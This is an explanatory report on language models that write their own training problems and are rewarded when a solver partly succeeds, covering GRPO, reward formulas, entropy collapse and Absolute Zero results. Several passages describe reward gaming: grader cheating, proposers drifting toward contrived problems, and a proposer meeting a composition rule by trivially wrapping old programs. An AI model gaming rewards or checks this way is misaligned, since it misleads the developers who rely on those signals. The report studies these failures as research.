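# Language models that write their own training problems and are rewarded when a solver sometimes succeeds

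## What a proposer and a solver are, and why one is paid for the other's partial success

After learning from a large body of text, language models acquire much of their skill at mathematics and programming by practising on problems whose answers a program can check. A model attempts each problem many times, and its developers adjust it to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. People usually supply the problems, but in a proposer–solver system a language model called the proposer writes them, and a solver attempts them and trains on the results. The proposer and solver can be separate models or two roles played by the same model. The proposer is also trained. It receives little or no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right, and more for one that the solver gets right only some of the time.

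The two best-known systems of this kind are *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) and *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025). *Absolute Zero* checks answers with a Python interpreter, while *R-Zero* has no outside check and treats the solver's most common answer as correct.

### One problem, from proposal to update

*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) breaks the loop into five steps: propose, execute, gate, solve and update. A made-up problem shows how the steps fit together.

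The proposer receives a prompt asking for a short Python function and an input to run it on. It writes a function that adds up a list of numbers one at a time and resets the running total to zero whenever it is a multiple of five, and it supplies the list 3, 4, 8, 2, 9. The interpreter runs the function. The total goes 3, 7, 15, back to zero, 2, 11, so the answer key is 11. The problem must then pass the gate, a rule for which problems may enter the training data. The gate in Pu and colleagues' experiments runs each program twice and rejects it if it fails or gives two different outputs. The running-total problem passes.

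The solver gets the function and the list and has to predict the output without running any code. It makes eight attempts, with some randomness in each so that they differ. In three it answers 11, in four it overlooks the reset and answers 26, the plain sum, and in one it answers 9. The verifier is whatever checks whether an answer is right. Here it compares each answer with the interpreter's output and marks three attempts 1 and five attempts 0.

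For the solver, each mark is the reward for one attempt, and the update makes the reasoning that led to 11 more likely and the reasoning that led to 26 less likely. The proposer's reward for writing the problem depends on the share of correct attempts, three in eight, and its update compares this reward with those of its other proposals. Suppose the proposer had also written a function that adds two small numbers, which the solver got right all eight times, and one so tangled that no attempt succeeded. Both receive no reward, so the update makes problems like the running total more likely. The loop then repeats with a slightly different solver, for which the same problem may already be easier.

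The details vary between systems. Pu and colleagues sample eight attempts to score a proposal and a separate sixteen to train the solver. They use one model as both proposer and solver, with a different prompt for each role, as do Zhao and colleagues, so training in one role also changes the other. Huang and colleagues start with two copies of the same model and train them in turns, freezing each while the other learns.

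### How a mark becomes a change in the model

The solver's half of the loop predates the proposer and is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. Developers had been scoring a model's answers with a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. *Tulu 3* kept the training objective but replaced that network with a verification function, which gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and zero otherwise. The method needs a problem and its answer but no worked solution, because the model produces its own reasoning and only the final answer is scored. A simple check is harder to fool than a reward model, but it can still be fooled. Barber and Denain, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at firms that build training tasks, who consistently named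 cheating on the grader as their main worry about quality.

A mark of 1 or 0 still has to become a change in the model's weights. The common method is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor trained an additional network, typically about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of attempts at the same problem and uses the group's own average as the yardstick. If attempt *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is

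*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − average of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training raises the probability of each token in an attempt if the attempt's advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. In the running-total example, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each of the three correct attempts has an advantage of +1.29 and each of the five wrong attempts has an advantage of −0.77.

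If all eight attempts are right, every reward is 1, the average is 1, and every numerator is zero. If all eight are wrong, every reward and the average are 0, so every numerator is again zero. The standard deviation is also zero in both cases, so the formula strictly gives zero over zero, which training code treats as zero. Because no attempt scored better than the others, the problem contributes nothing to the gradient, which the optimizer uses to update the weights.

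Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out the size of the update exactly. When *k* of *G* attempts are correct, the update equals a direction (away from the wrong attempts, toward the correct ones) multiplied by √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*. For a group of eight the formulas give:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt | Multiplier on the update |
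|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0.48 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The multiplier is fairly flat at middling success rates and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. One success in eight gives two thirds of the maximum. GRPO therefore provides a strong reason to avoid proposing problems the solver always or never solves, but only a weak reason to prefer four successes in eight to three. This result applies to right-or-wrong marks and the first update after sampling. It also leaves out the penalty that many systems add to keep a model close to its starting point. That penalty can change the weights even when all the marks agree, but it carries no information about how to solve the problem.

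Unanimous groups are common in practice. If a solver's true chance of success on a problem is *p*, eight attempts all succeed or all fail with probability *p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸. That is under 1% when *p* is one half, and about 66% when *p* is 5%. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with 64 recorded attempts at each by the model Llama-3.1-8B. At a group size of eight, 44% of the problems would give no gradient, and at a group size of 64, 17% still would. These figures are for one fixed model on one collection, and the proportions change during training. *DAPO* (2025), a report on a large open training system, shows that the share of problems with only correct attempts rises as the model improves. The system therefore samples more problems than it needs and discards those on which the attempts all succeed or all fail. Adding this filter raised the model's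 score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, from 42 to 50 points, the largest gain from any of the five changes in the report's sequence. Because the filter was added last, this result doesn't show how much it would have achieved without the other four.

Such a filter discards useless problems only after the solver has attempted each one eight or sixteen times. A proposer that learned not to write them would save those attempts.

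### What the method is for

The cost of writing training problems varies widely. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) put the cost of building DeepMath-103K, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, at roughly $138,000 and 127,000 hours of processor time. That is little more than a dollar a problem, excluding computing. For tasks in which a model has to repair a code repository or operate office software, the people Barber and Denain interviewed mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 each, and in rare cases $20,000. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing for each task during training, so even these tasks may cost less to write than to train on. Using a proposer also costs money, because the solver must attempt every candidate problem before the proposer's reward is known. A proposer seems to save the most on tasks that an expert would otherwise have to write.

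A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful as the model improves. Zeng and colleagues showed this with programs that generate endless problems of one type at an adjustable difficulty. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to sort lists of numbers by reasoning alone. When they fixed the difficulty in a low range, the share of problems the model solved on only some attempts eventually fell to zero, because it had mastered everything the generator could produce. When they fixed a wide range that reached far beyond the model's ability, some problems always gave mixed results, but far fewer than when the difficulty rose as the model improved, and the model learned less. In the adaptive version, they raised the top level by one whenever the model got at least 90% of problems at that level right.

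The same group took a small model that had stopped improving on its original training set of about 136,000 problems. Another 3,600 hours of processor time on those problems raised its average over six benchmarks by 0.49 percentage points, while about 1,100 hours on the adaptive generators raised it by 3.37 points. The generators brought new kinds of problem as well as adjustable difficulty, so the sorting experiment is cleaner evidence for the effect of adjusting difficulty.

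None of this requires a trained proposer, however. Zeng and colleagues wrote all 400 of their generators by hand, and a counter sets the difficulty. They tried having leading language models build the generators, but found it hard to keep the questions unambiguous, the problems valid and varied, and the checkers robust. A language model that writes problems freely can go beyond the types someone thought to program, but some of its problems will be wrong or unclear. Zhao and colleagues add the more speculative motive that a system that has surpassed people may have little left to learn from problems people write.

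### A guess about learning

This report distinguishes three terms. The *solve rate*, written *s*, is the share of a solver's sampled attempts at one problem that a checker marks correct. It applies to a particular solver at a particular time, and with few attempts it is only a rough estimate of the solver's true chance of success. Three successes in eight attempts, for example, give a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 76%. A *learnability reward* is a reward for the proposer that is zero or low when the solve rate is 0 or 1 and higher in between. Systems differ in how the reward varies between those extremes. *Learning progress* is the measured change in a learner's performance that results from practice. Measuring it would require testing the solver, training it on the problem, testing it again, and subtracting the first score from the second.

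An intermediate solve rate is a guess about future learning, not a measurement of it, and the literature does not clearly separate the two. Zhao and colleagues write of a model proposing tasks that "maximize its own learning progress", and they define their learnability reward as capturing the expected improvement from training on a task. But they compute it from the solver's success rate on the task before any such training, without comparing the solver before and after.

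Huang and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for aiming at a solve rate of one half. They measure how much a solver still has to learn by how far it is from an ideal solver, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Citing earlier work, they state that this divergence is at least *s*(1 − *s*)/(2β²), where *s* is the solve rate and β is a constant of the training setup. This lower bound is largest at *s* = ½, but the actual divergence may be very large even at a solve rate of 5%, where the bound is small. The distance to an ideal solver also doesn't measure how much the solver will improve in the next training step.

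The guess can fail, for example on a problem whose answer depends on the toss of a fair coin. The solver will always be right about half the time. Most groups of eight attempts contain both right and wrong answers, so GRPO makes nearly full-size updates, but these push toward "heads" after some groups and "tails" after others, and they cancel out over time. A solver can also go from three successes in eight to eight in eight by memorising one answer, which doesn't help it with any other problem. The guess can also undervalue a problem that nobody solves today but that becomes solvable next week, which is why one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested keeping some tasks with a success rate of zero in the mix.

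Partial success is still a useful basis for the reward because estimating it takes only a handful of attempts, whereas measuring learning progress takes a training run and two tests for every candidate problem. Rewarding it also rules out the problems most likely to give the current solver no gradient.

A model that sets itself problems at the edge of what it can do looks, at first sight, like an *autotelic* learner. An autotelic learner (from the Greek for "self" and "end") represents, generates, selects and pursues its own goals, either for the sake of the activity or to learn.

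Anyone who builds the loop has to decide how to shape the proposer's reward, what will check the answers, and how to detect and prevent drift, in which the proposer moves toward ambiguous, noisy or contrived problems that earn reward without teaching the solver. It is also unclear whether training the proposer helps, compared with leaving it unchanged and filtering its problems. The philosophical question is whether such a proposer is the closest artificial analogue yet to a learner that sets its own goals out of interest, or whether it resembles one only in writing its own problems.

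## Choosing the proposer's reward

Published systems differ mainly in how they reward intermediate solve rates. Some give the proposer a higher reward for a problem the solver gets right once in ten attempts than for one it gets right half the time, and others do the reverse.

### Five formulas

Zhao and colleagues set the proposer's reward to the solver's failure rate, 1 − *s*, except that it is zero when *s* is 0 or 1. The reward is therefore highest for problems that the solver almost never solves. With eight attempts, one success earns the proposer 0.875, four earn 0.5 and seven earn 0.125.

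Huang and colleagues use the function 1 − 2|*p* − ½|, which rises linearly to 1 at *p* = ½ and then falls linearly back to 0. They treat the solver's most common answer to each question as a pseudo-label, in place of an answer key. Their *p* is the share of the solver's ten answers to a question that match this pseudo-label, so it measures agreement rather than solve rate.

Another reward that peaks at one half is *s*(1 − *s*), the variance of a right-or-wrong mark, which reaches at most 0.25. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, a system whose proposer writes questions from documents, reward a problem for bringing the variance close to that maximum:

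exp(−(*s*(1 − *s*) − 0.25)² / 0.02)

Because 0.25 − *s*(1 − *s*) equals (*s* − ½)², the formula simplifies to exp(−(*s* − ½)⁴ / 0.02). The fourth power gives the curve a flat top and steep sides. Three successes in eight attempts give a reward of 0.99, compared with 0.75 under the tent, and one success gives 0.37. The reward is lowest, at 0.04, when the solve rate is 0 or 1.

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, train a proposer to write theorems for a solver to prove. They return to using the solver's failure rate as the reward, but give no reward for a problem if the solver never solves it or if its solve rate is among the highest 30% in the batch. They then multiply the reward by a quality score from another model.

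| Reward | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 0.25 | *s* = 0.5 | *s* = 0.75 | *s* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Tent (applied to the agreement rate) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Variance-targeting (SPICE) | 0.28 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Failure rate with batch cut-off | 0.90 or 0 | 0.75 or 0 | 0.50 or 0 | 0.25 or 0 | 0.10 or 0 |

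The low values in the variance row don't weaken the reward, because GRPO rescales the rewards it compares. Multiplying every reward by four would therefore have no effect on training, and it would change the row to 0.36, 0.75, 1.00, 0.75, 0.36, much like the tent and SPICE rewards.

The running-total problem from the previous section shows a larger difference. Three of the eight attempts gave the correct answer, 11, four gave 26 and one gave 9. The failure-rate reward is 0.63 and the SPICE reward is 0.99. The agreement rate is four in eight, so the tent reward is 1, its maximum, even though the pseudo-label, 26, is wrong. An ambiguous question that split the solver's answers in the same way would get the same tent reward.

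The batch cut-off makes a problem's reward depend on the other problems in the batch. Suppose a batch has ten problems, of which five go unsolved and the others have one, one, two, three and four successes in eight attempts. The three easiest, with two, three and four successes, earn nothing, while each problem with one success earns 0.875. In an easier batch, where the solver gets three problems right every time, a problem with four successes would earn 0.5. If 70% or more of a batch goes unsolved, every solved problem falls in the easiest 30%, so the formula as written rewards none of the problems.

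Most of these systems add reward terms unrelated to difficulty. Zhao and colleagues give −1 to a proposal that fails their validity checks and 0 to a valid problem that the solver never solves. Liu and colleagues give −0.1 for an invalid question. Huang and colleagues give 0 for a badly formatted question, the same as for one on which all the solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues also penalize repetition. They group the questions in a batch by how many word sequences they share, then subtract from each question's reward its group's share of the batch. The total reward cannot fall below zero. In a batch of 128, a question with 31 near-copies loses 0.25. Without this penalty, the solver's average on mathematics benchmarks fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

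### What a handful of attempts does to the reward

All of these formulas use the observed solve rate, but a proposer can only influence the true chance of success, *p*. This distinction has a large effect on the failure-rate reward.

With *n* attempts, the failure rate averages 1 − *p*. The rule then cancels the reward whenever every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ and would otherwise have earned a full 1. When every attempt succeeds, the failure rate is already zero and there is nothing to cancel. The expected reward is therefore

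(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The expected reward is largest when 1 − *p* equals *n* raised to the power −1/(*n* − 1). For eight attempts, the peak is at *p* ≈ 0.26, with an expected reward of about 0.65. For 16 attempts, it is at *p* ≈ 0.17, with an expected reward of about 0.78, and for 64 it is at *p* ≈ 0.06. Under this reward, the number of attempts therefore affects which problem difficulty is rewarded most, as well as how precisely the solver's success rate is measured.

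| Expected reward | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.25 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.75 | *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, 8 attempts | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Failure rate, 16 attempts | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Tent on the solve rate, 8 attempts | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Variance, 8 attempts | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
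| Variance-targeting (SPICE), 8 attempts | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Zhao and colleagues describe their reward as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty, "where the solver occasionally succeeds". The formula itself keeps rising as *s* approaches zero, so the peak at moderate difficulty comes from estimating *s* with a small sample of attempts. Liu and colleagues, who reran *Absolute Zero* for comparison, report that each proposer reward is based on eight attempts, so the effective target is about one success in four.

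The variance behaves better because its expected value is (1 − 1/*n*)*p*(1 − *p*), so the number of attempts changes the scale but not the order of the problems. Sampling also removes most of the difference between the variance and the SPICE reward, because the SPICE reward's flat top and steep sides almost disappear when the solve rate is uncertain. As a fraction of its peak, the expected SPICE reward with eight attempts is 0.35 at *p* = 0.1 and 0.75 at *p* = 0.25, compared with 0.36 and 0.75 for the variance.

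An average over eight attempts can also depend heavily on luck. If a problem's true success rate is 5%, all eight attempts fail about 66% of the time, and the failure-rate reward is then zero. About 28% of the time, exactly one attempt succeeds and the proposer receives 0.875, the highest reward available. A single proposal's reward is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty. Zhao and colleagues compare each reward with the average for proposals of the same task type, in batches of 64, and the effect of luck averages out only over many comparisons.

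Whether the lower target matters depends on how much the solver gains from a hard problem. Under GRPO, the size of the solver's update is proportional to the square root of *s*(1 − *s*). At *p* = 0.26 this is 88% of the maximum, so the solver loses little when the proposer aims there. Zhao and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both modify this update. Liu and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation of each problem's marks, and Zhao and colleagues divide by a single standard deviation for all solver attempts at a task type. In both cases the expected update is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 77% of the maximum at *p* = 0.26 and 56% at *p* = 0.17. Under the failure-rate reward, doubling the attempts from eight to 16 therefore improves the estimate of difficulty but lowers the target from 0.26 to 0.17, where the solver's expected update is smaller.

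### A direct comparison

Liu and colleagues trained the same four-billion-parameter model with four different proposer rewards inside their own system and averaged its scores over eleven benchmarks. The untrained model scored 35.8. Training raised the score to 40.7 with the failure-rate reward, 41.4 with a plain threshold, 43.6 with the tent and 44.9 with their own reward. The threshold gives 1 to any problem that the solver gets right in one to seven of eight attempts and 0 to the rest.

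The failure-rate result may not come from a test of the reward. Its eleven benchmark scores are identical to those Liu and colleagues report for the complete *Absolute Zero* system, which writes programming tasks and uses no documents. If the result describes that system, the 4.2-point gap between it and the SPICE reward reflects much more than the change in reward formula.

The threshold is a cleaner comparison because it rules out the same useless problems but rewards the remaining solve rates equally. It scored 3.5 points lower than the SPICE reward, which is some evidence that favouring the middle helps more than only avoiding the extremes. However, Liu and colleagues report one score per reward without error bars, and the 1.3-point difference between the tent and the SPICE reward is too small to choose between two formulas with such similar expected values.

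### The theoretical case for even odds

Huang and colleagues justify the tent-shaped reward with the earlier lower bound of *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²) on the solver's Kullback–Leibler divergence from an optimal solver. They draw partly on *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which is about selecting existing problems and gives a more careful version of the argument.

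"Optimal" has a specific meaning here. The optimal solver has the highest possible reward after subtracting a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. To get from the starting model to this optimum, one multiplies the probability of every correct response by e^(1/β) and rescales so that the probabilities again add up to 1. For right-or-wrong marks the distance between the two then has an exact formula:

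ln(1 − *p* + *p*·e^(1/β)) − *p*/β

Expanding this in powers of 1/β gives *p*(1 − *p*)/(2β²) as the first term. *Online Difficulty Filtering* accordingly calls the variance the leading component of the distance, and shows that the two are exactly proportional when rewards follow a Gaussian distribution, which marks of 0 or 1 do not. The next term in the expansion is *p*(1 − *p*)(1 − 2*p*)/(6β³), which is positive for problems the solver fails more than half the time and negative for those it solves more than half the time. The distance is therefore larger for a hard problem than for an easy one with the same variance.

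The first term is also not a true lower bound for such marks. At *p* = ½ and β = 1, the exact distance is 0.120, slightly below the supposed minimum of 0.125. The approximation is much worse with a lighter penalty. At *p* = ½ and β = 0.1, the exact distance is 4.3, while the supposed minimum is 12.5. For this β, the exact distance peaks at 6.7 near *p* = 0.1, and even at *p* = 0.05 it is 6.5, which is larger than at *p* = ½. For small β, the peak lies close to *p* = β. Huang and colleagues train with a penalty weight of 0.01. If that is the β of their formula, the argument from distance would favor problems the solver gets right about once in a hundred attempts.

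That would be a bad target, because the solver would usually produce no correct answer to learn from in eight attempts. The size of the update measures how far the next training step moves the solver, which even a valid lower bound would not, so it is a better reason to aim for intermediate success rates.

The argument also assumes that the reward is correct. In the formula, *p* is the probability that a response earns the reward, and Huang and colleagues substitute the agreement rate for it. If the pseudo-label is wrong, the "optimal" solver gives the wrong answer more reliably, so a large distance to that solver is not a reason to favor the problem.

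In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) explain the 50% target without the formula. They argue that a problem that is too easy for a given model has no structure left for it to learn, and one that is too hard is effectively noise. This supports intermediate difficulty, but it gives no reason to prefer a 50% target to a 25% one.

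### When the solver's answers lose variety

Every reward above needs a solver that sometimes gives different answers to the same problem. Reinforcement learning tends to reduce that variety, which researchers track with entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A solver with very low entropy writes almost the same solution eight times. Its solve rate on most problems is then 0 or 1, whatever their difficulty, and nearly all proposals earn the same reward. Because the proposer learns from differences in reward between proposals, it then learns almost nothing.

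The loss can be severe. If the solver's true chance of success on a typical problem moves to 1% or 99%, all eight attempts have the same result 92% of the time. With the tent-shaped reward, the agreement rates all move toward 1 as the solver repeats the same answers, and the reward again falls to zero.

Bailey and colleagues observed this in a system that works on 3,323 theorems in Lean, a formal language whose compiler checks proofs. They tried two methods of training the solver. The first, CISPO, scores each attempt against the others at the same problem, as GRPO does, but limits the size of updates differently. The second, which they call REINFORCE-1/2, raises the probability of only the correct proofs and skips any problem with a solve rate above one half.

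With CISPO, the solver's entropy collapsed quickly, solve rates clustered at 0 and 1, and the proposer failed to learn. Bailey and colleagues also fitted a curve to the share of theorems solved so far to estimate where it would level off. For CISPO, this estimated limit was essentially the same with and without a proposer, so the synthetic problems did not raise it. With REINFORCE-1/2, entropy stayed stable, the proposer learned to produce problems with a spread of solve rates, and the estimated limit was 7% higher than for REINFORCE-1/2 without a proposer.

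The comparison links the proposer's failure to the solver's training method, but it does not show which part of the method matters. CISPO makes wrong attempts less likely as well as making correct ones more likely, and it keeps training on problems that the solver already solves most of the time. When seven of eight attempts succeed, it gives the one failure a large negative advantage (−2.65 by the GRPO formula), which may remove what variety is left. REINFORCE-1/2 learns only from correct attempts and skips problems that the solver usually solves. The learning rates also differed, but CISPO lost entropy faster even though its learning rate was a third of REINFORCE-1/2's.

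The proposer also seems to affect the solver. When Bailey and colleagues trained the solver with REINFORCE-1/2 on the fixed theorems alone, its entropy still declined, though more slowly than under CISPO. Entropy held steady once the proposer supplied new problems, and they suggest that the new problems stabilised it. If so, a proposer that loses its reward signal also stops supplying the problems that would have kept the solver's answers varied, which makes the collapse worse.

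A different reward formula would not help here, because all five give every problem the same or nearly the same reward once every solve rate is 0 or 1. More attempts per problem recover some of the signal but take more compute, and if a problem's true success rate is 1%, 64 attempts will still all fail 53% of the time. For developers who want to keep a method like CISPO, Bailey and colleagues recommend changing the solver's training instead, with a bonus for entropy or a penalty for moving away from the original model.

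## Running the loop with a code interpreter as judge

A learnability reward is only as reliable as the marking of the solver's answers. For questions about what a program does, a Python interpreter can mark answers correctly with very little compute, because running the program gives the answer. Zhao and colleagues built the Absolute Zero Reasoner as a first version of their scheme. It uses only questions of this kind, and one model both writes and solves them.

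### Three tasks from one program

Every task starts from a program, an input, and the output that the program gives for that input. The system hides part of this triplet, and the solver has to supply it.

In a *deduction* task, such as the running-total problem, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output. In an *abduction* task, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. Any input that works counts as correct, because many inputs can lead to the same output. In an *induction* task, the solver writes the program from a few input-output pairs and a short message from the proposer. The message narrows the choice, since infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples. The interpreter also runs the solver's program on inputs the solver has not seen, so a program that only lists the answers from the examples fails.

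One program in Zhao and colleagues' paper takes a list and a number *k*, and returns the length of the longest unbroken stretch of the list with at most *k* different values. For the list 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 and *k* = 2, the output is 4, from the stretch 1, 2, 1, 2. In a deduction task, the solver has to work out that the output is 4. In an abduction task, it is given the output 4 and could answer with the list 7, 7, 7, 7 and *k* = 1. In an induction task, it would see several inputs with their outputs and have to write the function.

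### Starting from the identity function

Zhao and colleagues supply one triplet, whose program returns its input unchanged, and note that the model could start without it. Before training updates any weights, the model writes more triplets, using earlier ones as examples, until it has four times the batch size, or 256 for a batch of 64. The triplets go into buffers, one for each task type, which grow throughout training.

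For each new deduction or abduction task, the system puts six random past triplets from the buffer in the prompt and asks for something different. For an induction task, it gives the proposer an existing program and asks for new inputs and a message. Every valid triplet enters the buffer regardless of its reward, and old triplets fill out any batch with too few valid proposals. The changing examples seem to matter, because a seven-billion-parameter model finished 5.3 points lower in math and 0.8 points lower in code when Zhao and colleagues replaced them with a fixed prompt. They also tried drawing mostly recent triplets, but saw signs of collapse and went back to drawing evenly from the whole buffer.

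The "zero" in the name means that nobody collected problems or answers for this training, but people still shaped it. In the prompts, they presented each proposal as an I.Q. test for a "test subject", asked for programs that need several steps of reasoning, and suggested ingredients such as trees, graphs and recursion. The model had also learned from a large body of human-written code before the loop began.

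### What the interpreter checks

A proposed program must run on its input without an error and return something. It must not use any of 15 forbidden modules, some of which could interfere with the computer (*subprocess*) and others of which make the output depend on chance or the clock (*random*, *time*). Finally, two runs must give the same output, which is an approximate test of whether the program always does. A program that returned an unusual value one time in ten would pass 82% of the time, so the ban on *random* probably excludes many programs that this test would miss. The section on drift describes training without such checks.

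A program can pass all of the interpreter's checks and still be pointless. Zhao and colleagues print an abduction task that the proposer described as a puzzle about reconstructing a matrix from a jumbled list. The program uses only the list's length, so any list of the right length is a correct answer. A late step that supposedly transforms the result returns it unchanged.

The solver's reward also doesn't reflect errors in its reasoning. In an induction example from Zhao and colleagues, the solver miscalculated two of the five outputs, suspected that the outputs in the task were wrong, and then submitted the correct program anyway. This attempt earns full reward because the interpreter runs only the final program, so training makes the faulty reasoning more likely along with the correct answer.

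### Two correct attempts in eight

Suppose the proposer has written the longest-stretch program as a deduction task and it has passed the checks. The solver makes eight attempts, and two give the correct output, 4. The solve rate is 0.25, and the proposer's reward is the failure rate, 0.75. These eight attempts are used only to score the proposal. The solver then trains on one more attempt, so scoring a new proposal takes eight times as many attempts as training on it.

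The composite reward gives the solver 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the requested format, and −1 for an answer that breaks the format. An invalid proposal also gets −1.

With only one training attempt per problem, GRPO has no group to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues instead use a method they call Task-Relative REINFORCE++, which keeps the same advantage formula but takes the average and standard deviation from the batch, separately for each of the six combinations of role and task type.

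If all task types shared one average as their baseline, attempts at a harder type would look bad even when the solver did well for that type. Using a separate baseline for each type corrects for the difference in difficulty.

If half of the 64 deduction answers in a batch are correct and the rest are wrong but properly formatted, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.75. A correct answer then has an advantage of +1 and a wrong one −1. Correct answers get +1 even on a problem that the solver always gets right, which would contribute nothing under GRPO. Each success on such a problem reinforces whichever solution the solver wrote. These updates cancel out over many attempts, but they add noise to training.

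For the proposer, suppose that 16 of its 64 deduction proposals are invalid, 16 are valid but always or never solved, and 32 earn 0.75, including the longest-stretch program. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.72:

| Proposal | Reward | Advantage with 16 invalid proposals | Advantage with none invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of eight attempts correct | 0.75 | +0.87 | +1.00 |
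| Valid, but always or never solved | 0 | −0.17 | −1.00 |
| Invalid | −1 | −1.57 | – |

The last column assumes that the proposer has stopped writing invalid programs and that its 64 proposals split evenly between the other two kinds. While invalid programs are common, the update mostly teaches the proposer to write valid ones. Once it can, the difficulty of its problems has more effect on the update.

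### Results on models from 2024

Zhao and colleagues trained several models for 500 steps and tested them on three code benchmarks and six math benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the code and math averages.

| Starting model | Code | Math | Overall | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Coder | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 | +5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 | +7.0 |
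| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 | +10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Coder | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 | +13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 | +3.2 |

These 2025 results come from models released in 2024. Much stronger models have appeared since, and the results don't show how much the loop would improve them.

The 7B coder model scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparison model, which had trained on 57,000 math and science problems. The coder model also had the highest code average, by 0.3 points. In math alone, three of the models trained on human-written math problems scored higher, at 41.6, 44.3 and 45.8. The coder model's overall lead comes from doing fairly well in both math and code.

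The 15.2-point rise in math is striking because the model had practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues contrast it with an average math gain of 0.65 points for six models trained on curated coding problems. Four of those six started from an instruction-tuned model that already scored 37.0 in math, so they had less room to improve. The other two are a fairer comparison because they started from the same coder model as the one that wrote its own tasks, and they gained only 3.6 and 4.6 points.

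The low starting scores also suggest that the loop may partly have drawn out ability the models already had. In math, the untrained 7B coder model scored 13 points lower than the instruction-tuned model of the same size and family. Among the coder models, the math gain grows with size, from 7.7 to 15.2 to 22.8 points, but the code gain does not (3.7, 5.0 and 3.6). Only the math results therefore support the claim that larger models benefit more. The largest coder model, at 14B, also had the most room to recover in math, where it started lower than the 7B model.

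The loop improved Llama by 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 points gained from training on human-written math problems. Zhao and colleagues tested the loop's individual parts on the general 7B model. Training on all three task types gave an overall score of 46.8, compared with 43.8 for deduction and abduction and 43.3 for deduction alone. Leaving the proposer untrained lowered the score by 1.4 points, less than removing task types did.

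### Variants that did not help

Zhao and colleagues also tried and dropped several changes. In one, they required the proposer to build a new program from one to three of its earlier ones half the time, hoping that this would make programs harder. The proposer often wrote a program that called an old one and returned the result unchanged, which met the requirement without adding difficulty. Running the code could expose such shortcuts, but the researchers left that for later work.

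Rewarding the proposer for complex programs, or for programs unlike the examples in its prompt, made no significant difference. Measures of complexity and diversity rose during training even without these rewards. Some of the added complexity may have been unnecessary, because the programs the solver wrote to reproduce the same behaviour in induction tasks were slightly simpler on average. Adding a fourth task type, in which the solver predicted which error a faulty program would raise, made no noticeable difference. Seeding the buffer with programs from LeetCode, a site of programming exercises, gave higher scores on code benchmarks at first, but this advantage later disappeared, and math scores were lower than with the usual start.

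Zhao and colleagues also tried removing two kinds of hints from the programs. Comments often explained what a program did, so they removed them before the solver saw it. Performance fell significantly, perhaps because the comments had made some otherwise unsolvable tasks solvable. Some programs also contained global variables that revealed the answer, especially in abduction tasks. Removing these variables lowered performance on the self-play tasks, and Zhao and colleagues left them in, arguing that the solver still has to reason even when the answer is visible. The drop is weak evidence for this, since scores on those tasks should fall once the answers are gone. Leaving the variables in also means that a solver can have a high solve rate on a task because the program contains the answer.

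### The "uh-oh moment"

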